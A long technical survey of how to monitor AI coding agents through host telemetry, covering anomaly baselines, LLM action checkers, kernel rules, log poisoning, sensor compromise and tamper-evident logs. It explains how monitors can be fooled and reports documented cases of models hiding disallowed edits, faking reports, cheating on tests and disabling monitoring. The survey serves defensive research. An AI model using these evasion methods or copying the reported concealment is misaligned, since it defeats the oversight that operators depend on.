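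2. **Split each run into units.** A run that visits both departments becomes two shorter sequences, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. **Turn the units into rules.** A language model extracts the conditions behind each result, for example that knee pain led to orthopaedics. It then merges similar cases, so the rule for orthopaedics might cover knee pain and arm pain.
4. **Check new runs.** TraceAegis splits a new run in the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rule.

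A run *P* is normal only if it passes both the order check and the meaning check:

$$\text{Normal}(P) = \text{Struc}(P) \land \text{Sem}(P)$$

An agent that fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms fails the order check. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the order check, because the sequence of tools is familiar, but fails the meaning check.

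Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 77.7% and 75.7%. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content.

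Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but it follows from their other figures. Their accuracy scores match a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. In that case, the false-alarm rate depends only on recall (the share of abnormal runs caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). For DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic agent, it is

$$\text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.963 \times \frac{0.033}{0.967} \approx 3.3\%$$

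The false alarm rate ranges from 1% to 36% across five language models and both agents. Even at 3.3%, a company with 1,000 normal runs a day would get about 33 false alarms a day.

When the runs were not split into levels, accuracy with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 94.7% to 42%, worse than a coin toss. The rules had become muddled, and one mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology.

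TraceAegis also did well in a trial at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent's work has five stages in a fixed order. The company's red team, staff who act as attackers, created 140 abnormal sequences, and TraceAegis caught 132. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had run the code to check its findings. The trial is a useful case study, but it used staged attacks and gives no false-alarm rate for the agent's everyday work.

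The method works much less well for a general coding agent, which edits a file, runs a test and edits the file again. The level-assignment algorithm puts tools that alternate like this on the same level, so the order check no longer restricts them. If the harness offers only a shell, every run is a series of calls to one tool.

Installing the new package exposes the same weakness. The installation is one more shell call, so it would pass the order check. Whether it passed the meaning check would depend on how broad the rule for repairing tests had become. A workflow baseline built from host processes would probably flag the package manager the first time it ran, but after retraining on that run, the baseline might accept any package. TraceAegis also never discards a learned relation between tools, so relations learned from an old model would still be accepted after the model was updated.

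### A baseline for each role or owner

A package that is new to one agent may be routine for others that do similar work. The analyser could therefore build one baseline for a group of agents, such as all those that write web software or all those that belong to one team.

A baseline shared by agents in the same role could remove many false alarms. Suppose each of 200 coding agents installs one package a week that it has never used. Separate baselines would produce 200 alarms a week. If another agent in the same role had already used nine out of ten of those packages, a shared baseline would produce about 20. It would also make some unusual behaviour obvious, because an agent that only processes invoices has little reason to install anything.

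But a broader role also gives an attack more normal behaviour to blend in with. Coding agents as a group contact many addresses and read many kinds of file. If somebody compromised a popular package, agents throughout the role might install it within hours, and its behaviour would then look normal against the baseline. Peers that run the same model also provide weaker evidence of what is normal than the same number of independent programs.

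The analyser also has to assign each event to the right owner. Errico distinguishes the person an agent acts for, the service account it uses, the agent's session, and its role and privileges. A host record may contain only the account, so if the coding agent runs under the developer's own account, the baseline will mix the developer's activity with the agent's unless the sensor also tracks which processes the harness started.

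Process ancestry can also lead a detector to attribute activity to the wrong agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes experiments that were run using an AI coding agent. When one experiment started a tool server, the detector attributed the server to that coding agent, which was an ancestor of the server but not the agent under test. A company whose agents start other agents could build its baselines from similarly misattributed activity.

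### Checking actions against the instructions

An analyser can also check whether an action fits the developer's request, however common or rare the action is. Errico describes an agent preparing for a meeting with a customer. The agent looks up the account and reads the customer's emails, one of which mentions a competitor's prices. It then searches for data on the competitor and ends up opening confidential strategy documents. Nobody has attacked the agent, and each step has a plausible reason.

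In AARM, Errico proposes converting the request and each action into numbers that represent their meaning, then pausing the agent when the distance between the two grows too large. AARM is a specification, so it gives no error rates for this measure. A single distance also seems too crude to judge the package, because the name of a date library has little in common with a request to repair a test, even though the repair may need that library.

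A second language model can take more context into account, as in AgentSight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a check of this kind, which runs before a tool call and can block it. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the second model to approve something. It also removes the tool results, which may contain injected instructions. Including the explanations and tool results made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. When it received only the tool calls, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

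The check has two stages to limit computation. The model first gives a one-word answer for each call, with a bias towards blocking. Only the calls it flags go to a slower second stage, where it reasons before answering.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real actions that exceeded the request | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
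| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic employees' everyday use, while the figures for TraceAegis come from generated runs and staged attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which normally skip the check. If they did, the rate among the calls that need checking would be higher. At 0.4%, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. After each false alarm, the agent would usually need one more attempt.

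The miss rate is much less certain. Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is only about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also cannot yet confidently measure how much its own monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

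In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check doesn't require a definition of normal behaviour, but it does have to determine what the user agreed to, which a short request often leaves unclear.

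People may do worse when they review one command after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Apollo Research, an outside company, separately inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The check missed 12% of those attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

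Anthropic says its two-stage check adds a small number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to each call, but doesn't give the delay in seconds. The slow stage handles about one harmless call in twelve, and it can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two prompts differ only in their final instruction. Zavrak's detector can classify a session without a large language model, but only after the session has ended, when the package would already be installed.

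By default, Anthropic's check allows packages that the project already lists as requirements. If the date package isn't listed, the second model must decide whether a request to fix a test covers installing it. That model is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses itself as unauthorised until the user agrees, so it might well block the installation. The developer could then approve it.

That decision concerns the install command and comes before the package's script runs. A host sensor could record which files the script reads and which addresses it contacts, and a second model could compare those events with the request. But text inside the records might mislead that model, and its error rate on host telemetry could be quite different from 0.4%.

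### Rules that don't depend on normal behaviour

An operator can instead forbid particular actions, however normal they look. A complete policy for a coding agent is hard to write, but a short list of prohibitions is manageable. The list that Bühler and colleagues tested caught most of the hidden actions.

Errico argues that rules applied to kernel events can settle only some decisions. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but reading the records and then emailing them to an outsider could be a serious breach. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is correct if the user asked the agent to clear out test data. Kernel events don't include the user's request or the meaning of the data, so Errico concludes that a kernel monitor should serve as a backstop for a monitor that has this context. When even that monitor has too little information, AARM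 calls for delaying the action.

Errico accepts that some actions can be judged without context. A kernel rule can block a connection to a known malicious address or access to a protected file, even if the agent has bypassed the harness. But an action that is forbidden in every context can still be hard to recognise in the kernel. Deleting a production database, one of Errico's examples, may appear there only as data sent over a connection.

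Kernel rules can also include a little more context than Errico allows. In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a person chooses one of three settings for each listed file or folder: allow, deny or "no egress". A model may suggest the settings, but the agent's task can't start until the person's choices are in force. A process may read a "no egress" file, but afterwards it can't send anything over the network. This restriction spreads much as Agent-Warden's marks do, and also through pipes.

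Errico writes that, without context from the application, the kernel cannot determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. ContractWarden can enforce a rule against this if somebody has declared which files are sensitive. But it has no information about the transfer's purpose, so it would block the transfer even if the developer had asked for it.

Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the intended result. In one test, a process could send data over an open connection until it read a restricted file, and then could not. The tests show that the rules work on the paths the system covers, but they don't measure how often the rules would obstruct ordinary work.

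With enforcement on, programs that did little except access files took 12% to 13% longer on a virtual machine and 36% to 62% longer on a physical one. A real agent would probably slow down less, because it spends much of its time waiting for the model.

The restriction also lasts as long as the process does, which could stop an agent altogether. If the harness runs under these rules and a test prints a restricted file to it through a pipe, the harness inherits the restriction and can no longer contact the model's provider. That may be the right result, since the next prompt would have sent the file's contents off the server, but the developer would be left with an agent that can't continue.

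With explicit rules, it would not matter whether the agent had installed the date package before. The company could allow downloads only from its own package registry and deny the agent's processes access to private keys. An installation that followed both rules would raise no alarm. If the package's script tried to open a private key, the kernel would deny access and the analyser would receive an alarm worth investigating. If the package simply calculated some dates wrongly, on purpose or by accident, it would break neither rule, and the company would have to find the fault by reviewing or testing the code.

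## What can false data do to the monitor?

Rules, baselines and checks against the developer's request all depend on accurate records of what happened on the host. But records may be invented, altered or missing. Even accurate records can mislead, for example when an attack consists entirely of routine-looking actions. The table sorts these cases by where the false picture arises.

| Where the false picture arises | Assumption that fails | What the analyser receives | Main defence |
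|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shaped to look normal | Misuse looks unusual | True records of routine-looking events | Record more about each event, and forbid some outcomes outright |
| The agent's untrue report of its own work | The agent's account matches its actions | A claim with no matching events on the host | Check claims against host records |
| A compromised sensor | The sensor reports what the host did | Plausible records with events missing or invented | Compare them with an observation from outside the host |
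| Records changed or withheld in transit or storage | The analyser holds what the sensor sent | Gaps, repeats or altered entries | Number the records, compare counts, use tamper-evident logs |
| A baseline learned from contaminated data | The training period was normal | True records of misuse that score as normal | Vet the training data and keep older baselines |
| Log text that a language model reads as an instruction | Text in a record is only data | True records with words that steer the verdict | Separate untrusted text and restrict the model's output |

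### Routine-looking actions and untrue reports

A mimicry attack imitates normal behaviour. Mutz and colleagues describe one that makes the same system calls as a legitimate run, in the same order, but uses them for malicious actions. Such attacks can evade detectors that consider only the order of calls. They don't tamper with the telemetry, so protecting the sensor or the log doesn't help.

Recording more about each event makes imitation harder, which is why Mutz and colleagues added system call arguments to their detector. They concede that it will miss an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones, but hope that future attacks will stand out on at least one feature. This is less likely with a coding agent, because its normal behaviour is so varied. Banning the agent from opening private keys may help more.

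An agent's untrue report is easier to check. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) finds that mundane problems, such as a broken tool or a file the agent can't open, trigger these reports. The agent may fabricate a file and claim to have downloaded it. Suppose the coding agent needs sample data from a server that is down, so it writes plausible numbers into a file and reports a successful download. The harness log contains the claim and perhaps a summary of the data. A provenance graph of activity on the host would show that a process wrote the file without receiving anything from the network.

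The same comparison works for a claim that the tests passed, because a test run starts processes and ends with an exit code. It doesn't work in every case, because a genuine file may come from a local cache without a new connection, and a search that runs on the model provider's machines leaves no separate trace on the host whether or not it succeeds.

### Compromised sensors and damaged records

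A compromised sensor can send false records that are well formed and arrive on time. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this weakness using the trust boundary, the line between components an adversary may control and those it may not. Audit logs, system-call records and eBPF sensors are on the same side of that line as the host's operating system, so once an intruder controls the kernel, none of them can be used to verify the others. The results of Cui and colleagues, who trust the kernel but not the harness, therefore hold only while no compromised agent has gained kernel-level privileges.

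Records can also be lost or deleted after an accurate sensor has sent them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events that a client emits with those that the analyser receives. If the sensor counted 50,000 events in an hour and the analyser holds 48,700, then 1,300 are missing. The cause could be an overloaded buffer, a network fault or somebody deleting records, so the comparison shows where to investigate but not what happened.

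The sensor can also send a short message every few seconds, even when the agent is idle. The analyser can then tell an idle agent from one whose records are missing because of the blind spots or lost packets that *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) warns about. Numbering and timestamps also expose replayed records, which may be genuine but old.

None of these measures detects records that are false when the sensor creates them, because a compromised sensor can number them correctly. Tamper-evident logs have the same limit, since they only make later changes detectable.

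### Baselines learned from bad data

Mutz and colleagues say that a baseline's training data should be as complete and as free of abnormal events as possible. They consider obtaining such data a separate, difficult problem and don't address it, but they note that some models tolerate a little contamination.

Their string-length model shows how much a little can matter. In the earlier example, normal paths averaged 30 characters with a variance of 100, so a path of 230 characters scored 0.0025. Now suppose that 1% of the training paths were 230 characters long because of an attack. The mean rises to 32 and the variance to 495, and the same path scores

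$$\frac{495}{(230-32)^2} \approx 0.013$$

With an alarm threshold of 0.01, the path would have raised an alarm before the false data was added to the training set, but would not now. Discarding the longest 2% of training paths would solve this problem but cause some false alarms on long, genuine paths. The method of Hofmeyr and colleagues is more fragile because it stores every distinct window of calls, however rare, so a single bad run is enough to make the method treat that run's windows as normal. Requiring several occurrences would help, but it would also exclude rare but harmless windows.

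An operator with many hosts can look for a single source with too much influence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests flagging a source that accounts for, say, 90% of a tool's bad results. It also recommends auditing changes to the rules that define success and failure, since anyone who can edit those rules doesn't need to contaminate the data. Before replacing a baseline, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side and have a person review anything that only the new one accepts. For coding agents, there may be a lot to review after every model update, but still less than the whole training set.

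### Log text that a model reads as an instruction

Much of the text that a language-model analyser reads in its records comes from outside, since file names, command lines and error messages can all contain words chosen by somebody else. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions in cloud services, assumes that an adversary can write text that appears word for word in the telemetry. According to the paper, earlier log-analysis systems such as LogPrécis and CIAF did not treat telemetry as untrusted.

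The damage from false data depends on what the analyser is allowed to do. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), misleading telemetry has led AI agents that manage computer infrastructure to compromise their own systems. If an analyser can only write verdicts, the worst outcome is a wrong verdict.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* addresses this problem by splitting each record into fields the provider generates and fields the client supplies. For host telemetry, the kernel generates the time, process number, type of call and result, while programs supply file names and arguments. The system shortens the supplied text, neutralises special characters and marks the text as data before the model receives it. The code that links events never uses the raw text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a related defence, which cleans telemetry according to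 its structure, blocked the attacks on infrastructure agents without harming their normal performance.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) compares four set-ups for a model that reviews logs:

- **Plain.** The model receives the records as ordinary text.
- **Structured.** Labels surround each field, and the prompt describes the contents as untrusted data.
- **Sanitised.** A filter also replaces suspicious phrases.
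- **Constrained.** The labels remain, and the model's answer must take a fixed form, such as benign, suspicious or malicious.

The paper presents these defences as baselines, not complete solutions. A filter will miss unfamiliar wording. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers stops it from passing on injected text, but a misled model can still choose "benign". It would be safer to let the model add alarms but never cancel alarms raised by fixed rules. However, the model could then no longer dismiss false alarms from those rules, which is one of the main reasons for using it.

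### The limit on any detector

Better analysis can't make up for reports that carry no trace of misuse, and a short proof shows exactly how much a detector can achieve. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the analyser receives report *x* in normal use, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that it receives *x* during misuse. A report can be one record or a whole day's telemetry. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

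$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no report can occur under both.

Any detector amounts to a choice of *a*(*x*), the probability of raising an alarm on report *x*. For most detectors *a*(*x*) is simply 0 or 1. The detection rate *D* is the sum of *a*(*x*)*Q*(*x*) over all reports, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the sum of *a*(*x*)*P*(*x*). So

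$$D-F = \sum_x a(x)\,\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) \;\le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \big(Q(x)-P(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because neither dropping the negative terms nor raising *a*(*x*) to 1 in the positive terms can lower the sum. The last step follows from the fact that both distributions add up to 1. The positive and negative differences are therefore equal in total size, so each total is half the sum of the absolute differences.

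If falsification makes *Q* equal to *P*, the distance is 0 and *D* equals *F*. The detector then does no better than raising alarms at random, and an alarm gives no information about whether misuse occurred. A larger language model would not help, because it too can only set *a*(*x*).

Take a server that sends one of three reports each hour about the agent's network connections. The percentages are invented for illustration.

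| Hourly report | Normal use | Misuse, true reports | Misuse, partly falsified | Misuse, fully falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection except to the model's provider | 70% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Connection to a familiar address | 28% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Connection to an unfamiliar address | 2% | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Distance from normal use | | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

With true reports, an alarm on unfamiliar addresses catches 60% of misuse and flags 2% of normal hours, a difference of 58 percentage points. Extending the alarm to familiar addresses raises the difference to its maximum of 60 points, but it then flags 30% of normal hours, which few operators would accept. With full falsification, the alarm on unfamiliar addresses catches 2% of misuse, the same rate at which it flags normal hours.

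Full falsification is difficult because the false reports must keep matching normal use in everything the analyser records, including the timing and combinations of events. Small differences can add up over time. If the hours are independent, an hourly distance of 0.01 between false and normal reports can grow to as much as 1 − 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.21, over a day. If the hourly distance is 0, the total stays at 0 however long the analyser waits.

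One observation outside the falsifier's control can restore a difference between the alarm rates in misuse hours and normal hours. Suppose the company's network switch, a separate device, counts the data the server sends anywhere except to the model's provider. The count exceeds 50 MB in 3% of normal hours and 70% of misuse hours. An alarm based on that threshold alone gives a difference of 67 percentage points, even though the host's own reports are worthless.

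Comparing the two sources can work even better. In normal use, the switch should almost never record a large transfer while the host reports no connection. Suppose this happens in 0.1% of hours because the clocks are slightly out of sync. If the intruder invents host reports without regard to the real traffic, the contradiction occurs in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of misuse hours. The comparison catches less misuse than the count alone but raises one-thirtieth as many false alarms. Both rules fail if the misuse changes nothing that the switch records.

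Gan and colleagues tested a much less conventional way to observe the host from outside. Their system uses radio receivers to pick up electromagnetic emissions from the host's hardware, which vary with its workload. In the main test it caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1.16%, so the total variation distance between attack and normal emissions in that test data must have been at least 0.988. With another pair of radio frequencies, it caught 90.3% of attacks from a smaller set. The researchers acknowledge that an intruder with administrator rights could alter the host's workload to make activities harder to tell apart.

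### How many sensors are enough

When several sensors measure the same quantity, the analyser can compare their readings. Suppose at most *q* of the sensors give false values and the rest give the true one.

If at most *q* sensors can report false values, the monitor needs only *q* + 1 sensors to expose a false value. At least one of them reports the true value, so any false value will differ from it. With only *q* sensors, all of them could report the same false value.

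If at most *q* sensors are false, 2*q* + 1 sensors are enough to recover the true value by majority vote, because at least *q* + 1 report the true value and at most *q* can report any other. With 2*q* sensors, the vote could be tied. An operator who expects at most one false sensor can detect a false value with two sensors and recover the true value with three.

Real measurements differ slightly, so the analyser needs some tolerance before it declares a disagreement. It can also use the median of 2*q* + 1 readings, of which at most *q* are false. This median always lies within the range of the true readings, because at least *q* + 1 readings would have to be false for it to fall above or below them all. If sensors can stop reporting but never report false values, *q* + 1 sensors are enough to recover the value, because any reading that arrives is true.

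The conditions count sensors as separate only if someone would have to falsify each one separately. Auditd, Sysdig and an eBPF probe on the same server count as one sensor because they all depend on the same kernel. An intruder who controls that kernel can falsify all three at once, and their records will agree. Sensors that share an administrator account, or that send unprotected records through the same relay, also count as one.

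If three sensors each have an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least two are false is about 0.03%. If a single kernel takeover has a 1% chance of happening and falsifies all three, the majority is wrong 1% of the time. Three sensors in one kernel still help against ordinary faults, because each has its own buffer and one may keep a record that another drops.

Network traffic leaves the machine, so it is fairly easy to measure with a second sensor, but a file read on a local disk is usually harder to check this way. If the coding agent reads a private key, there may be no sensor outside the kernel to confirm or contradict the record of that read.

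### Intruder, misled agent or the agent itself

False data can look the same whoever produced it, but the remedy depends on who did. An outside intruder may know how the analyser works and may gain enough privileges to alter the sensor, the records in transit and the training data. The operator then needs evidence from outside the host and may have to rebuild the machine.

A misled agent follows somebody else's instructions with whatever rights the company gave it. If it runs under an ordinary account, it can make false claims, choose routine-looking actions and put misleading words in file names, but it can't alter the kernel. Making the model more resistant to injected instructions reduces this risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated success rate was 8.5% against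 GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a rate of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a similar Gray Swan benchmark. A stronger automated attacker was trained on the test scenarios and given 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, even when additional safeguards were in place. These tests cover harmful actions in general, and only some of those actions would falsify telemetry.

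An agent can also misreport its work with no adversary involved, often because it is trying to finish a task. To tell the three cases apart, an analyst can check whether the responsible process descends from the harness, which would point to the agent, and whether the prompt contains injected instructions. An intruder who controls the host could falsify the process's ancestry.

### What developers have documented

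AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a model and what went wrong. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the most detailed account of concealment. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model occasionally took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them. One version found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history. A working kernel sensor set to record file writes would still have recorded those edits.

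Another version, limited to read-only actions, tried to post a comment online using a command that also printed a false note saying nothing was being posted. Earlier versions, when auditing software for flaws, sometimes inserted a flaw and presented it as an existing one. In fewer than ten cases, an earlier version put instructions into its work to sway a language model that kept rejecting the work. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to fool most models, but the agent did it without any outsider's prompting.

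| Source | Model | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Disallowed action followed by attempted concealment | Under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, earlier versions | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
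| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Actions a user would strongly object to, including disabling monitoring | 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks (0.063%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 73 of 54,218 simulated tasks (0.135%) |

The rates have different denominators and cover different behaviour, so they can't be used to rank the models. OpenAI published four examples of Astra's flagged actions, all of which involve excessive access or permissions and none of which involves altered records. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none by the final version. If a company's 200 agents each ran 50 sessions a day, that rate would mean at most one cover-up every 100 days or so. But these figures count only what the monitoring caught, so they leave out any successful cover-ups.

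Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to bypass safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and no evasion of oversight. The later card for Mythos 5.1 reports no long-running deception and fewer false claims of completed work than in previous models. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the models Anthropic has tested that are most capable of completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

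Tests designed to provoke misreporting give much higher rates. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose for this purpose, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming checks it had not made. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. Apollo Research put both models in a simulated research task and found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a person asked about them. Apollo cautions that Astra often mentioned being tested, so its low rate is not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

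Sol's cheating also made an outside evaluation unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, which measures what AI models can do, found that Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. Sol extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of the longest task Sol could usually complete ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI described similar behaviour in its card for the model. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, so that developers can build tests and safeguards for such failures.

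For host monitoring, OpenAI's comparison of monitors is probably the most useful result. A monitor with access only to a model's actions could flag many highly destructive ones. It had difficulty detecting subtler misconduct, such as deliberately poor work, because honest mistakes look much the same. If the coding agent writes a weak test on purpose, the host records the same file write as it would for a weak test written by accident, even if the sensor is working perfectly.

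## How can the remote side check that the data is genuine?

Suppose the analyser receives a record that the coding agent's test run opened a source file at 14:03. Somebody may have changed the record after the sensor made it, other records from the same minute may be missing, or the sensor may have made a false record. Cryptography deals well with altered records, partly with missing ones and hardly at all with records that were false from the start.

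| Question | What helps to answer it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Has anybody changed the record since the sensor made it? | Chained tags, Merkle-tree logs | Whether the record was ever true |
| Are any records missing? | Sequence numbers, heartbeats | What the missing records contained |
| Was the record true when the sensor made it? | Remote attestation (in part), evidence from outside the host | Actions that leave no trace outside the host |

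### Tags that a later intruder cannot recompute

Intruders often tamper with logs. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding that analysts saw signs of tampering in 72% of attack investigations. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the entries a machine wrote before an intruder took it over.

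The method relies on hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly work back from the value to the data. A keyed hash also requires a secret key. The sensor and the analyser start with the same key, *K*<sub>1</sub>. For each entry *E<sub>i</sub>*, the sensor computes a tag *T<sub>i</sub>*, which is a keyed hash of the entry and the previous tag. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

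$$T_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K_i,\; E_i \,\Vert\, T_{i-1}), \qquad K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

Here MAC is the keyed hash, *H* is the ordinary one, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. *T*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. *Event auditing system*, the text of a patent on this kind of log, sets out the same steps. Four entries from a bad afternoon on the company server might look like this:

| Entry | Event | The tag covers | Key for the tag | Key left on the host |
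|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness starts a shell | Entry 1 and *T*<sub>0</sub> | *K*<sub>1</sub> | *K*<sub>2</sub> |
| 2 | The shell starts Python | Entry 2 and *T*<sub>1</sub> | *K*<sub>2</sub> | *K*<sub>3</sub> |
| 3 | Python opens a private key file | Entry 3 and *T*<sub>2</sub> | *K*<sub>3</sub> | *K*<sub>4</sub> |
| 4 | Python contacts an unfamiliar address | Entry 4 and *T*<sub>3</sub> | *K*<sub>4</sub> | *K*<sub>5</sub> |

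An intruder who gains administrator rights after entry 4 finds only *K*<sub>5</sub>. To make entry 3 record the opening of an ordinary source file, the intruder would need *K*<sub>3</sub> to compute a new tag, and getting *K*<sub>3</sub> from *K*<sub>5</sub> means reversing the hash twice. If the intruder edits the entry and leaves the old tag, the analyser will detect the change, because it has kept *K*<sub>1</sub> and can compute every later key and tag. Cryptographers call such a log forward-secure because a stolen key can't be used to forge entries written before the theft. Schneier and Kelsey's version also makes those earlier entries unreadable to the intruder, which is valuable if the log contains prompts.

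With *K*<sub>5</sub>, the intruder can still write a valid entry 5, whether its contents are true or false. In a message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey says the main caveat is that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them.

No copies of the old keys can remain, either. A snapshot of the virtual machine taken before entry 3 would contain a key that still works for that entry. If the company runs the coding agent as an administrator, the agent could read the current key with its first command, so the log would reliably protect only the entries written before that command.

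### Missing entries

If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still pass every check. Sequence numbers would reveal entries missing from the middle of the log but not from the end, so the analyser needs some other reason to expect more entries.

The sensor's regular messages, called heartbeats, can reveal deleted entries if they go into the log as numbered entries. If an intruder deletes entries 3 and 4 and then stays silent, the next heartbeat will be late. If the intruder instead sends a heartbeat tagged with *K*<sub>5</sub>, it has to be number 5, which shows that 3 and 4 are missing. Numbering it 3 would fail because the analyser checks entry 3 with *K*<sub>3</sub>.

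Heartbeats also go missing for harmless reasons, such as network trouble. If 200 servers each send one every five seconds, they send about 3.5 million a day. Losing one in 100,000 would give the analyser about 35 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would remove most of these, unless the losses come in bursts, but it would give an intruder another ten seconds before the alarm.

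Crashes cause a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues explain that if a machine crashes before saving its latest entries or tags, the log fails its check even though nobody has touched it. Dropped records have had even worse effects. Mishra and Sekar report in *Sealing the Window* that in earlier systems, a single lost record stopped the analyser from verifying any later ones. Their system, WinSeal, derives each record's key from its sequence number, so the analyser can skip the lost record and check the rest. This also lets several processor cores compute tags in parallel.

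Gaps in a log of tool calls need similar care. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that if a log contains no approval step, an auditor can't tell whether the step never happened or the system failed to record it. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

Tags can reveal that records are missing, but they can't restore them. Mishra and Sekar observe that without a record of what the intruder touched, analysts have to treat everything on the machine as compromised. Tags may still deter some intruders from deleting records, because a deletion is certain to be detected, while a trail left in place might never be read. To investigate, though, the company needs the records themselves, and the only safe copies are those that left the host before the intruder could delete them.

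### How quickly records leave the host

The obvious policy is to send each record away before the event it describes can go ahead, but nobody does this for every event because it takes too long. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending one 512-byte block over a fast internal connection took 19.4 microseconds, while sending 2,000 blocks together took 535 microseconds, or about 0.27 microseconds each. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, so sending them one at a time would slow it drastically.

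Batching leaves a tamper window, the time when a record exists only in the host's memory. The exposed records may include those of the break-in itself. On a server that makes 20,000 records a second, a ten-second window exposes 200,000 records, and a 15-millisecond window exposes 300.

Ahmad and colleagues set a time limit of 15 milliseconds for HARDLOG on all but the most critical events. HARDLOG slowed the machine by an average of 6.3% across a varied set of programs.

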